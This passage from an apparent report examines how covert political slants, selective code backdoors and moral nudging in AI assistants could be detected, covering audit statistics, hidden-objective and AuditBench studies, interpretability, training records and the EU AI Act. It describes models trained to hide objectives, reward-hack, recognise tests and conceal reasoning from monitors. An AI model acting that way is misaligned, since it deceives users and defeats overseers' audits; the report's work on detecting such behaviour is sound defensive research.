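Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number of answers. To detect a rise of one percentage point from a base rate of 20%, a tester needs

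16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.01² = 25,600

answers per version, or 51,200 for two versions. If a person took two minutes to grade each one, the grading would take about 1,700 hours, which is why testers usually rely on model judges. A beneficiary who settles for a slight tilt can therefore make it very costly to catch him.

### When nobody knows the trigger

These figures assume that the tester already suspects the right group. If the trigger could be any of 1,000 names, she has to test them all and apply a much stricter threshold. Detecting a gap of 8.2 points then takes about 1,270 answers per name instead of 420, or 1.27 million in total. If the trigger is a combination of two of these names, she has to test 499,500 pairs, which takes about a billion answers.

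Testing in two rounds would cut the number of answers needed from 1.27 million to about 200,000, but it would also lower the chance of detecting the real trigger from 80% to about 60%. She could first send 100 requests for each of the 1,000 names, then collect about 1,000 new answers for each of the 100 names with the highest flaw rates.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently, in about 70% of conversations. When acting on them would help a different politician, it did so at most once in 100 conversations.

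The researchers then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never succeeded, even when they knew what sort of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew the name, the most successful combination of technique and model worked in five of 30 attempts (17%). Auditors who also knew the trigger could check the name by replacing it with other politicians' names. The middle-sized model showed the loyalty in 18% of attempts with the right politician and in 4% to 8% with four others.

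Results from an automated auditing tool show the risk of false accusations. When the tool had complete information, the smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of 20 audits, but the same model without the training did so in 70%. An auditor with no untrained model for comparison could have mistaken an untrained model for a trained one. Outsiders who test a commercial assistant usually have this problem, because they have no version they know to be clean.

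### Judging a single answer

A matched-prompt test shows a pattern across many answers, but a user or regulator may want a detector that flags a single manipulated answer when it appears. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested such detectors on ten categories of "hidden intentions", their term for covert patterns in a model's answers that steer users towards some goal. The categories include unsafe code, political manipulation, emotional manipulation and hidden advertising.

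The researchers wrote 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category, and used instructions and simple rules to make two small models misbehave on certain topics. The models wrote unsafe Python code in one setting and unsafe Java code in the other. The political answers promoted right-wing extremism on immigration in one setting and left-wing extremism on equality in the other. Half the prompts contained the trigger. The researchers deliberately made the manipulation obvious, which made the detectors' task easier than it would be in real use.

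Classifiers trained on labelled examples did very well on new answers about the same topics, but failed to detect the same kind of manipulation on other topics. They also flagged honest answers that resembled the manipulated ones. A few categories seemed to be exceptions, but there the classifiers were detecting stock phrases. Classifiers trained on past cases may therefore be little use for detecting future manipulation on new topics.

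Model judges adapted better, especially when the researchers told them what to look for. With that hint, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of honest answers on average and missed 12% of manipulated ones. Without it, GPT-4.1 flagged 19% and missed 20%. Also without the hint, Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of honest answers, while OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% but missed 52% of manipulated ones. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer answers than GPT-4.1, at 10%, but missed more manipulation, at 27%. Listing all ten categories for the judges helped somewhat, but not as much as naming the right one.

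GPT-4.1's results for the three categories closest to political influence varied widely:

| Category | Honest answers flagged, with hint | Manipulation missed, with hint | Honest answers flagged, no hint | Manipulation missed, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 34% | 6% | 12% | 28% |
| Political manipulation | 1% | 2% | 25% | 1% |
| Emotional manipulation | 10% | 16% | 12% | 10% |

The excellent political result with a hint came from tests on extremist propaganda. The two profiles of Mayor Marsh would be a much harder test because they state the same facts. Some of the errors on code may be labeling errors, since a majority of three human annotators agreed with the label in only 35 of 40 sampled answers. But those annotators, all AI security researchers, agreed with one another less about code than about anything else, so there may be no clear distinction for a judge to learn.

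These errors also mean that matched-prompt tests need more answers. If a judge catches a share *c* of flawed programs and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones in both groups, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by *c* − *f*. For GPT-4.1 judging code with a hint, *c* − *f* is about 0.59. With this judge, detecting the Tibetan gap takes about 1,700 answers instead of 420.

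### Why most alarms are false

For single answers, the same errors are ruinous when manipulation is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. In a million answers, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 manipulated ones and wrongly flags 49,950 of the other 999,000. The share of alarms that are right is

900/(900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

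so fewer than two alarms in every 100 are real. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

At this prevalence, only about four in 1,000 alarms would be correct if GPT-4.1 performed at its average level without a hint. With a hint, its false-positive rate for political manipulation was 1%, which would still produce about ten false alarms for each correct one. That rate comes from only 195 honest answers. Some other judges raised no false alarms on those answers, but by the 3/*n* rule their true false-positive rate could still be 1.5%. To show that a detector's rate is below 0.09%, a tester would need about 3,300 honest answers without a false alarm.

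Nobody knows how common manipulation is in real use. Srivastav and colleagues found examples of all ten categories in commercial models, but these don't show how often it happens. A rate is available for one hidden behaviour, the safeguards that limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI. Anthropic released the model in 2026, and users couldn't see when the safeguards were active. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, they affected 0.03% of queries. At that rate, someone would need to send about 10,000 typical queries to be 95% sure of meeting the safeguards at least once, and might not recognise them even then.

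People knew about the limits because Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The disclosure still led to suspicion. The commentary describes people on Twitter confidently claiming that the real rate must be much higher, and warns that users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. The changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that by 11 June the company had changed how these safeguards behave.

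### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, namely dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's own scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

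OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers on non-political subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If 2% of answers concerned politics, the estimate would mean that fewer than 0.5% of those showed signs of bias. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users got ten answers a week, 0.01% would be 900,000 answers a week, and slanted answers about one country's election could easily number fewer than that. The estimate implies that the grader rarely flags unbiased answers in everyday conversations, but OpenAI gave no figure for how much bias it misses.

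Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model engaged equally well with both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5, which had no system prompt, while the Claude models had one with instructions to be even-handed.

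The two methods can miss different kinds of bias. A model could do well on Anthropic's test if it helps both sides equally when they ask but favours one side when a user asks a neutral question. OpenAI's neutral questions might expose that bias, unless the grader shares it.

Anthropic has kept using its test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a score of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, again with a Claude model as the judge. OpenAI seems not to have published a newer test. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which OpenAI updated two weeks before the midterms, still refers to the test from the previous autumn.

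Outsiders have reported much worse results. In Phan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% for consistency of tone, compared with the 95% Anthropic reported. The two figures could both be right, because Anthropic measured whether the model helps each side equally well, while Phan and colleagues measured whether it speaks of Obama and Reagan in similar ways. Bloomberg Government reported that Forum AI found failures of accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections. That figure doesn't separate bias from the other two kinds of failure.

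A model's apparent political lean can depend on which questions it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with those of left-wing members of parliament. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, the lean largely disappeared. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

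Neither company's test would catch most of the manipulation covered in this report. Both concentrate on American politics, and neither covers code. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, which seems to have caused much of Grok's slant in the voting test, and Anthropic's covers only a single reply to a short prompt. A model that favors one businessman could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and score well on both tests. Anthropic has published its questions and its instructions to the judge, so outsiders can repeat the test, but anyone can also train a slanted model on those questions to help it pass.

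### Judges that lean

A model judge can have a political slant of its own. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges from different companies on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the answers' average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5, respectively. The judges' scores were close to one another, and all three placed the balanced answer left of centre. The judges may share a bias, or the balanced answer may itself have leaned slightly left, so agreement between the judges doesn't show that their scores are right.

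This makes Anthropic's checks less reassuring. Its Claude judge agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. The models may agree more often than people do because they learnt similar habits from similar text. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A tester would want a judge to catch polite evasion of one side's requests.

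*Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the countries in questions about international conflicts, shows how to check an AI judge that scores answers. The researchers used a Claude model as the judge and tested only models from other families. They also had a second company's model rescore everything, hid the countries' names to see whether the scores changed, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The main conclusions held up under these checks.

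Even these checks could miss a judge with a narrow bias. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used several models to judge encyclopedia articles, describes DeepSeek as centrist by default but biased about particular political figures and bodies. Such a judge would look neutral on average but still be wrong about the party being tested.

An alternative is to have people judge whether answers are slanted. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across parties is better evidence of bias than complaints from one side, but people often fail to notice a slant when they see only one answer.

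### When the test differs from real use

A model that can recognise a test can behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Matched-prompt tests are easy to recognise because they repeat the same request with a different name and no history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded, and a September revision added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

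Reading a model's visible reasoning therefore helps only when the reasoning shows what influenced the answer. Grok's reasoning showed that it had searched for Elon Musk's opinions. But in an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model told to adopt a political identity and conceal it never mentioned the identity in its reasoning. The identity still affected the model's decisions at least as much as it did without the instruction to conceal it.

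Testers can make tests harder to recognize by taking real requests, with the users' consent, and changing one detail in each. They also have to send the requests through the product they want to evaluate. Most tests use the API instead of the app, and the results can differ widely. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time in Anthropic's app.

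The answer may not come from the model under test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt in its apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Through the API, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Anthropic's coding agent recorded the change of model only in a separate log. If one group's name set off the filter more often than another's, a tester who didn't check the log would be comparing two models without knowing it.

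Personal memory makes testing even harder, because a new test account has none. A slant aimed at users whose past conversations show that they are union members would never show up in tests on such an account. Princeton CITP dealt with this by recruiting real users. But even with memory turned off, according to the researchers, models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location, and either could trigger a slant.

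### What testing would expose first

Slanted answers about well-known people and groups are the easiest of the three forms to expose, because testers know which names to try and the differences can be large. By the sample-size rule, roughly 14 requests per group are enough to distinguish a 45% refusal rate, which CrowdStrike found for Falun Gong, from a rate near zero. About 23 profiles from each party would be enough to detect a gap between 95% and 60% in mentions of fraud convictions, as in the invented example. Showing that a difference is unfair is harder, and a slant for or against an obscure candidate could last for years because nobody thinks to test for it.

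Selective backdoors in code are easier to condemn, since few people would accept that a dissident group should get a less secure website, but they are harder to find. An outsider may have to try thousands of names, and a skilled attacker would choose flaws that scanners miss. The likely victims have an easier search because they know their own names. A ministry can send its real programming requests with and without the details that identify it, so it has only a few possible triggers to test instead of thousands.

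Moral nudging is the hardest to expose. If an assistant pushes everybody the same way, changing the user's name reveals nothing, because there is no unaffected group to compare. A tester can still compare the assistant with its rivals or its own earlier versions, and count moral remarks that users didn't request. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses model judges to flag something similar: moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. But a sudden rise in unrequested moral remarks could be an accident of retraining, and a nudge in the order of a list or the wording of a eulogy contains no remark to count. To measure the nudge in a eulogy, people would first have to agree on what the eulogy should have said, and collecting more answers won't settle that.

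## Detecting manipulation by examining the model and its training

An outside tester sees only an assistant's answers. The developer can also search the training data, inspect the calculations inside the model and look up who changed what. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its calculations too, but usually not its training data. These inspections can reveal a slant that testers would miss even after asking thousands of questions, and the developer's records can sometimes show who introduced it.

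### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how much this access helps. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learnt would get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and added made-up documents about them to the training data. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learnt a general objective and not just a list of habits. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

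Four teams then investigated the model. They knew that it might behave in worrying ways, but not how or why.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Internal features |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Internal features and questioning |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 6 | 10 | Questioning and keyword search |
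| 4 | Questions and answers only | None after more than 14 | More than 70 | None |

Teams 1, 2 and 3 succeeded by finding the made-up documents. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main collection, or one in 10,000, were made up, but a team that found one could easily compile the list of flaws.

One researcher found Team 1's solution using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one topic or pattern. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features responded. One of these features responded most strongly to the made-up documents. Team 2 was helped because the researchers who built the model had forgotten to remove hidden notes from 44 of about 70,000 training conversations.

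Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, and it never examined the model's weights. It started the model's answers with a phrase about what to avoid mentioning and let the model continue, and some of the answers mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when a search for an invented person's name found one of the documents.

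The training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the weights. Without the data, Team 4 had too many possible explanations and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, although it could have got the same hints by questioning the model. Asking the model about the Oxford study would have produced the whole list. The comparison is rough, because the teams differed in size and experience and only Team 4 consisted entirely of outsiders.

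Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 hadn't needed the model's internals either. When they entered the team's sentence into a simple program that searches for texts with a similar meaning, one of the made-up documents ranked 20th. The sparse autoencoder was more useful when the starting point was an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, because searching the data for similar examples usually failed.

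A political tilt could be much harder to find this way. The made-up documents stated the secret outright, but a developer who wanted to favour a senator could reward thousands of slightly warm profiles of her, none of which would look suspicious alone. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some of their techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from many scattered influences.

### The auditing benchmarks of 2026

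A test with one model and four teams can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, planting one of 14 behaviours in each and training it further not to admit the behaviour. Three of the behaviours resemble the forms of influence described here: subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, withholding information from users who might harm animals, and putting flaws into code that scores other AI systems. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success.

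Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations, so a moral tilt can be easy to find when it makes a model withhold information. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58% by having the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, from openings written by another model. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but many commercial assistants don't allow it.

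Tools that examine a model's internals did worse overall, and helped mainly with models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learnt from example conversations and had been given the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A careful insider would presumably try to build this kind of model.

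Some tools misled the agent. One adjusted the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, but this often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Confessions are weak evidence even without such adjustments. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Meta's Llama gave false confessions on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including that it had a hidden objective.

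Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make confessions more reliable. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. With the add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, barely above the 58% in the original benchmark, though the next-best tool in their own comparison reached only 53%. *WaXup* (2026) has since improved these self-descriptions by averaging the weights of the trained copies to make extra training examples.

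Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a reconstruction of the model from the four-team exercise. With it, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. Similarly, an auditor of a political model might learn that it praises a senator's budget and omits his conviction, but still have to work out that it favours him. The add-on also works less well on behaviours the model already had when the add-on was trained. In two such cases, the model described them 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the add-on. An outsider who has only a finished model would have to train the add-on when any slant was already present.

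Two other methods have done better on parts of the benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with an improved honesty adjustment, compared with 42% to 44% without it. But that test covered only the models that had learnt from documents, which are easier to audit. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that lightly retrains a model to reveal hidden behaviour. It worked on all seven AuditBench models tested, which were chosen by screening 13 and dropping six that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough. The screening was sensible for testing the method, but a model with a subtle political tilt might well have failed it.

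In all these tests, the auditors were looking for something planted, so the success rates don't measure how often they would accuse an honest model. One of Shenoy and colleagues' results suggests false accusations could be common. Their add-on labeled a model as deliberately underperforming in 33.0% of answers from models that were doing so and 15.8% of answers from models that were not. At those rates, most accusations would be false if few models are manipulated.

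### Knowing about a party and favouring it

A model has to represent politicians and parties internally to answer questions about them, so an auditor who finds a pattern of internal activity for a party has learnt little about whether the model favours it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to locate a pattern that corresponds to partisan identity, and showed that adjusting it changes the text the model writes. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can contain more information about people's political preferences than its answers reveal, but stresses that this doesn't mean the model has political beliefs.

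According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the key question would be whether one person or organisation has a special influence on the model's behaviour, compared with similar ones. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours Elena Marsh, the invented mayor. The auditor first finds the internal pattern that responds to Marsh, and the patterns for several mayors with similar press coverage. The auditor then needs a request where Marsh's interests are at stake but her record is irrelevant, such as ranking applicants for an arts grant when one of them ran her opponent's campaign. If suppressing the Marsh pattern moves that applicant up the list, and suppressing the other mayors' patterns in matching requests has no such effect, the model is probably giving Marsh's interests special weight. If suppressing the Marsh pattern only removes details such as the library closures from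 the model's answers, the pattern probably represents knowledge about her.

Real results would be harder to interpret. A pattern for Marsh may overlap with patterns for her city or party, so suppressing it could change the ranking for unrelated reasons. A famous person's pattern may also influence more answers just because the model has learnt more about that person. A narrow backdoor may involve only a learnt link between a name and a flaw in the code, not anybody's interests. According to the same agenda, such a link may leave less evidence to find.

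Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, came closest to this kind of test on models that people use. They compared the internal activity of two models and looked for features that only one had. In the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but amplifying the feature made it write propaganda, and suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully. The same adjustments had almost no effect on Meta's Llama, which had a feature for American exceptionalism instead.

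These features represent more than knowledge, because they changed what the models wrote. The Party feature led Qwen to bring up the Party's positions even in answers about other countries. Qwen also had a feature that responded to text about Falun Gong, but adjusting it had no consistent effect, so it may represent only knowledge of the group.

The method is better for finding leads than for proving anything. Most of the features it picked out did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers had expected the political ones because of earlier work. They also make no claim about whether anyone trained these features in deliberately or they came from the data. Even clear proof that a model gives somebody special weight would not show whether this was deliberate, just as Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions did not.

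### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Examination also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. First, whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor so well hidden that no efficient tester who sends inputs and reads the results can find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original. Second, for certain simple kinds of model, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and training data. A test is efficient if the time it needs doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

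Both results depend on assumptions from cryptography. The first requires digital signatures that nobody can forge, and the second requires that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. Most cryptographers accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

The theorem covers fewer kinds of political influence than its title suggests. The second result applies to networks far simpler than a language model. More importantly, the inputs that activate the backdoor must almost never occur in ordinary use, and making one requires a secret key. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a slant in everyday answers about a senator or a moral nudge in millions of drafts. It also doesn't cover a model that writes weaker code whenever a prompt mentions Uyghurs, because any tester can type the word. The theorem is most relevant to a selective backdoor that stays inactive until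 someone gets a secret marker into the target's files, and it means that an auditor who finds nothing can't certify that a model has no such backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking how the model was trained instead, for example by having the developer prove that it followed the agreed procedure. That proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data. It would help less when the customer relies on the developer to design the procedure.

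### Training records

Lamerton and Roger found that question-and-answer audits revealed little even when the auditors knew the beneficiary, though knowing did help. They also found that screening the training data revealed the planted examples. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that a model can pick up a trait from examples that seem innocuous. Screening can miss such examples, so an investigator also needs to know where the data came from.

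Banerjee and Aarne call for records of what data a developer used and where it came from, along with logs that nobody can secretly alter. A developer could compute a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit the fingerprints with an outside body before releasing the model. If someone later deletes incriminating examples, the files will no longer match the deposited fingerprints. This check can't detect data that was never recorded, so the training system would also have to reject any file without a recorded fingerprint.

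Auditing a model also does little good if the company then releases a different one. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore recommends auditing the trained model, tracking all its training data, and preventing anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely used model. Its author suspected in January 2026 that leading companies were only doing the audits. If so, the easiest way to deploy a slanted model would be to replace the audited one.

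Records can link a model's political slant to a decision someone made. If an investigator finds 3,000 flattering profiles of one senator in the training data, records can show who added them, when, and who approved it. Records may also reveal an innocent explanation, such as a contractor having copied the profiles from campaign websites. The instructions given to people who rate the model's answers are useful too, because the developer may have openly written there what it wanted.

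### System prompts and earlier versions

A published system prompt is useful only if outsiders can tell that it is the one in use. In the voting test, each request to Grok contained text that the researchers couldn't see, regardless of what xAI had published. A dated archive of prompts would help more, because an investigator could check whether a change in the answers followed an edit. An investigator with access to an internal log could then identify who made the edit. Without that access, outsiders couldn't check xAI's claim that an employee was responsible for the "white genocide" replies.

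Comparing versions can also show when a tilt began. Suppose a developer has kept 65 versions from one training run, and the first is clean but the last writes weaker code for Tibetan users. An investigator can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests narrow the change down to the interval between two neighbouring versions. For a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported, each test takes about 840 answers, or about 5,000 for the whole search. The investigator would want more answers than that, because each test of this size has a 20% chance of missing a real gap, and one miss would lead to the wrong interval. The method also assumes that the tilt appeared once and stayed.

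A developer can also compare the versions' internals. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this might have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering before its release. They also report that Anthropic used such comparisons to follow how training led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests. In early trials, however, their own method struggled to compare a model with a retrained version of itself, the comparison a developer would most often need.

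### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees can provide evidence of intent, which a model's answers and weights lack. An engineer may have read a message asking for kinder answers about a minister, or attended a meeting where a manager decided not to fix an accidental bias. That decision might leave no trace in the training data, because nobody changed anything.

A report from an employee still needs checking. He may have seen only part of a project, misunderstood a legitimate test or have a grudge against his manager. His claims are easier to confirm if he names a file and a date, which an investigator can compare with the fingerprints and logs. If a single person can edit the system prompt without review, there may be nobody else who knows about a change and could report it. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes tampering harder and ensures that someone else knows about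 it.

### Who can check what

The table assumes that the outside researcher can only send requests, that the open-weight holder has no training data, and that the regulator has the power to demand records and question staff. People lower in the table can generally also do what those above them can.

| Who is checking | Selective backdoors in code | Slanted answers about people and groups | Moral nudging |
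|---|---|---|---|
| User | Scan the finished code; repeat the request without identifying details | Repeat the question with another name; ask a rival assistant | Look for unrequested moral remarks; ask for a draft from another viewpoint |
| Outside researcher | Compare flaw rates for suspected targets | Measure differences in tone, facts, sources and refusals | Compare rival assistants and earlier versions |
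| Holder of open weights | Look for features that respond to a target and weaken the code | Amplify or suppress features linked to a person or party | Look for features that push answers towards a moral view |
| Developer | Search the data for flawed code linked to a target; trace who added it | Check the data, raters' instructions and prompt history | Check which moral framings training rewarded, and when they became common |
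| Regulator | Compare the deployed model and its data with deposited fingerprints | Question staff about instructions to favour or disfavour someone | Compare internal instructions with the published rules |

Someone who downloads a model's open weights can examine only that copy. A company that offers the same model as an assistant may have retrained it or added a system prompt, so its users may get answers he can't reproduce. A regulator can demand the developer's records, but only those the developer kept. If the developer's leadership is under suspicion, the regulator also needs its own testing tools, since people who can tamper with a model may be able to tamper with the program that monitors it.

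## What the law forbids and what would have to be proved

Even with a developer's records, a regulator must identify a law that someone has broken. Few laws mention slanted assistants, so most of the rules that could apply come from older law on scams, libel, hacking and faulty goods. These rules differ in whether an accuser must prove harm, falsehood or intent. In two recent American cases, officials acted without proving any of the three.

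### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on hidden influence. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* divide it into four conditions, and a breach must meet all of them:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
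2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission understands the ban.

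An authority doesn't have to prove intent. According to the European Commission, the ban can still apply when a model may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on misleading AI answers, interprets the article as covering only intentional manipulation, but that is hard to reconcile with the words "the objective, or the effect". The Commission does exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. A developer that found a slant and didn't correct it would struggle to use this exemption.

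If a million people asked the earlier care-home question and the assistant always opened with what children owe their parents, this might count as a subliminal technique. The European Commission applies the term to influence that people are unaware of, including its effects on their "value- and opinion-formation", and gives misdirection as an example. But most of its other examples are things like flashed images and inaudible sounds, and the developer could reply that every user was able to read the whole list.

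Distorted behaviour would be harder to establish. Suppose the nudge changes the decision of 1% of users, so that 10,000 people keep a parent at home who would otherwise have chosen a care home. The authority wouldn't have to identify them, because it only has to show that the system is likely to have this effect. But if half of all families would have chosen home care anyway, then by the sample-size rule used earlier, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes

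16 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.01² = 40,000

families for each version of the answer. The developer might be able to run such a comparison on its own users, but few outsiders could. The developer could also argue that the nudge didn't appreciably impair anyone's ability to decide, since 99 users in 100 made the same decision as before.

Then there is the harm. Caring for a parent at home can cost people their jobs, savings or health. Suppose this happens to 200 of the 10,000. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the individual effects to be "material and significant in each case". A million moments of guilt would therefore probably not add up to significant harm, while 200 ruined carers might. Measuring the extra cases is practically impossible. If 2% of the million families would have suffered this kind of harm anyway, the nudge raises the rate to 2.02%, and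 detecting that takes

16 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.0002² ≈ 7.8 million

families per version, many more than ever saw the nudge. The authority would have to argue from the known risks of home care instead. The requirement of a "plausible" link may allow this.

The ban is even less suited to a nudge that changes someone's vote or view of abortion. The main harms it covers are physical, psychological, financial and economic. In one European Commission example, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the chatbot is unlikely to do significant harm. A developer that is sure its moral cause benefits people could argue that its nudges are unlikely to do significant harm either.

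The ban may cover a selective backdoor in code more easily than a moral nudge, because the user installs software he believes to be safe and a break-in can cause serious financial harm. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that detects when it is being tested and suspends its bad behaviour until the test ends.

Other duties in the AI Act apply even when no one has been harmed. Developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. It also enforces the Article 5 ban when the same company makes both the model and the assistant, while national authorities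 handle most other cases. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could provide evidence of intent. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They concerned safety, security, training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

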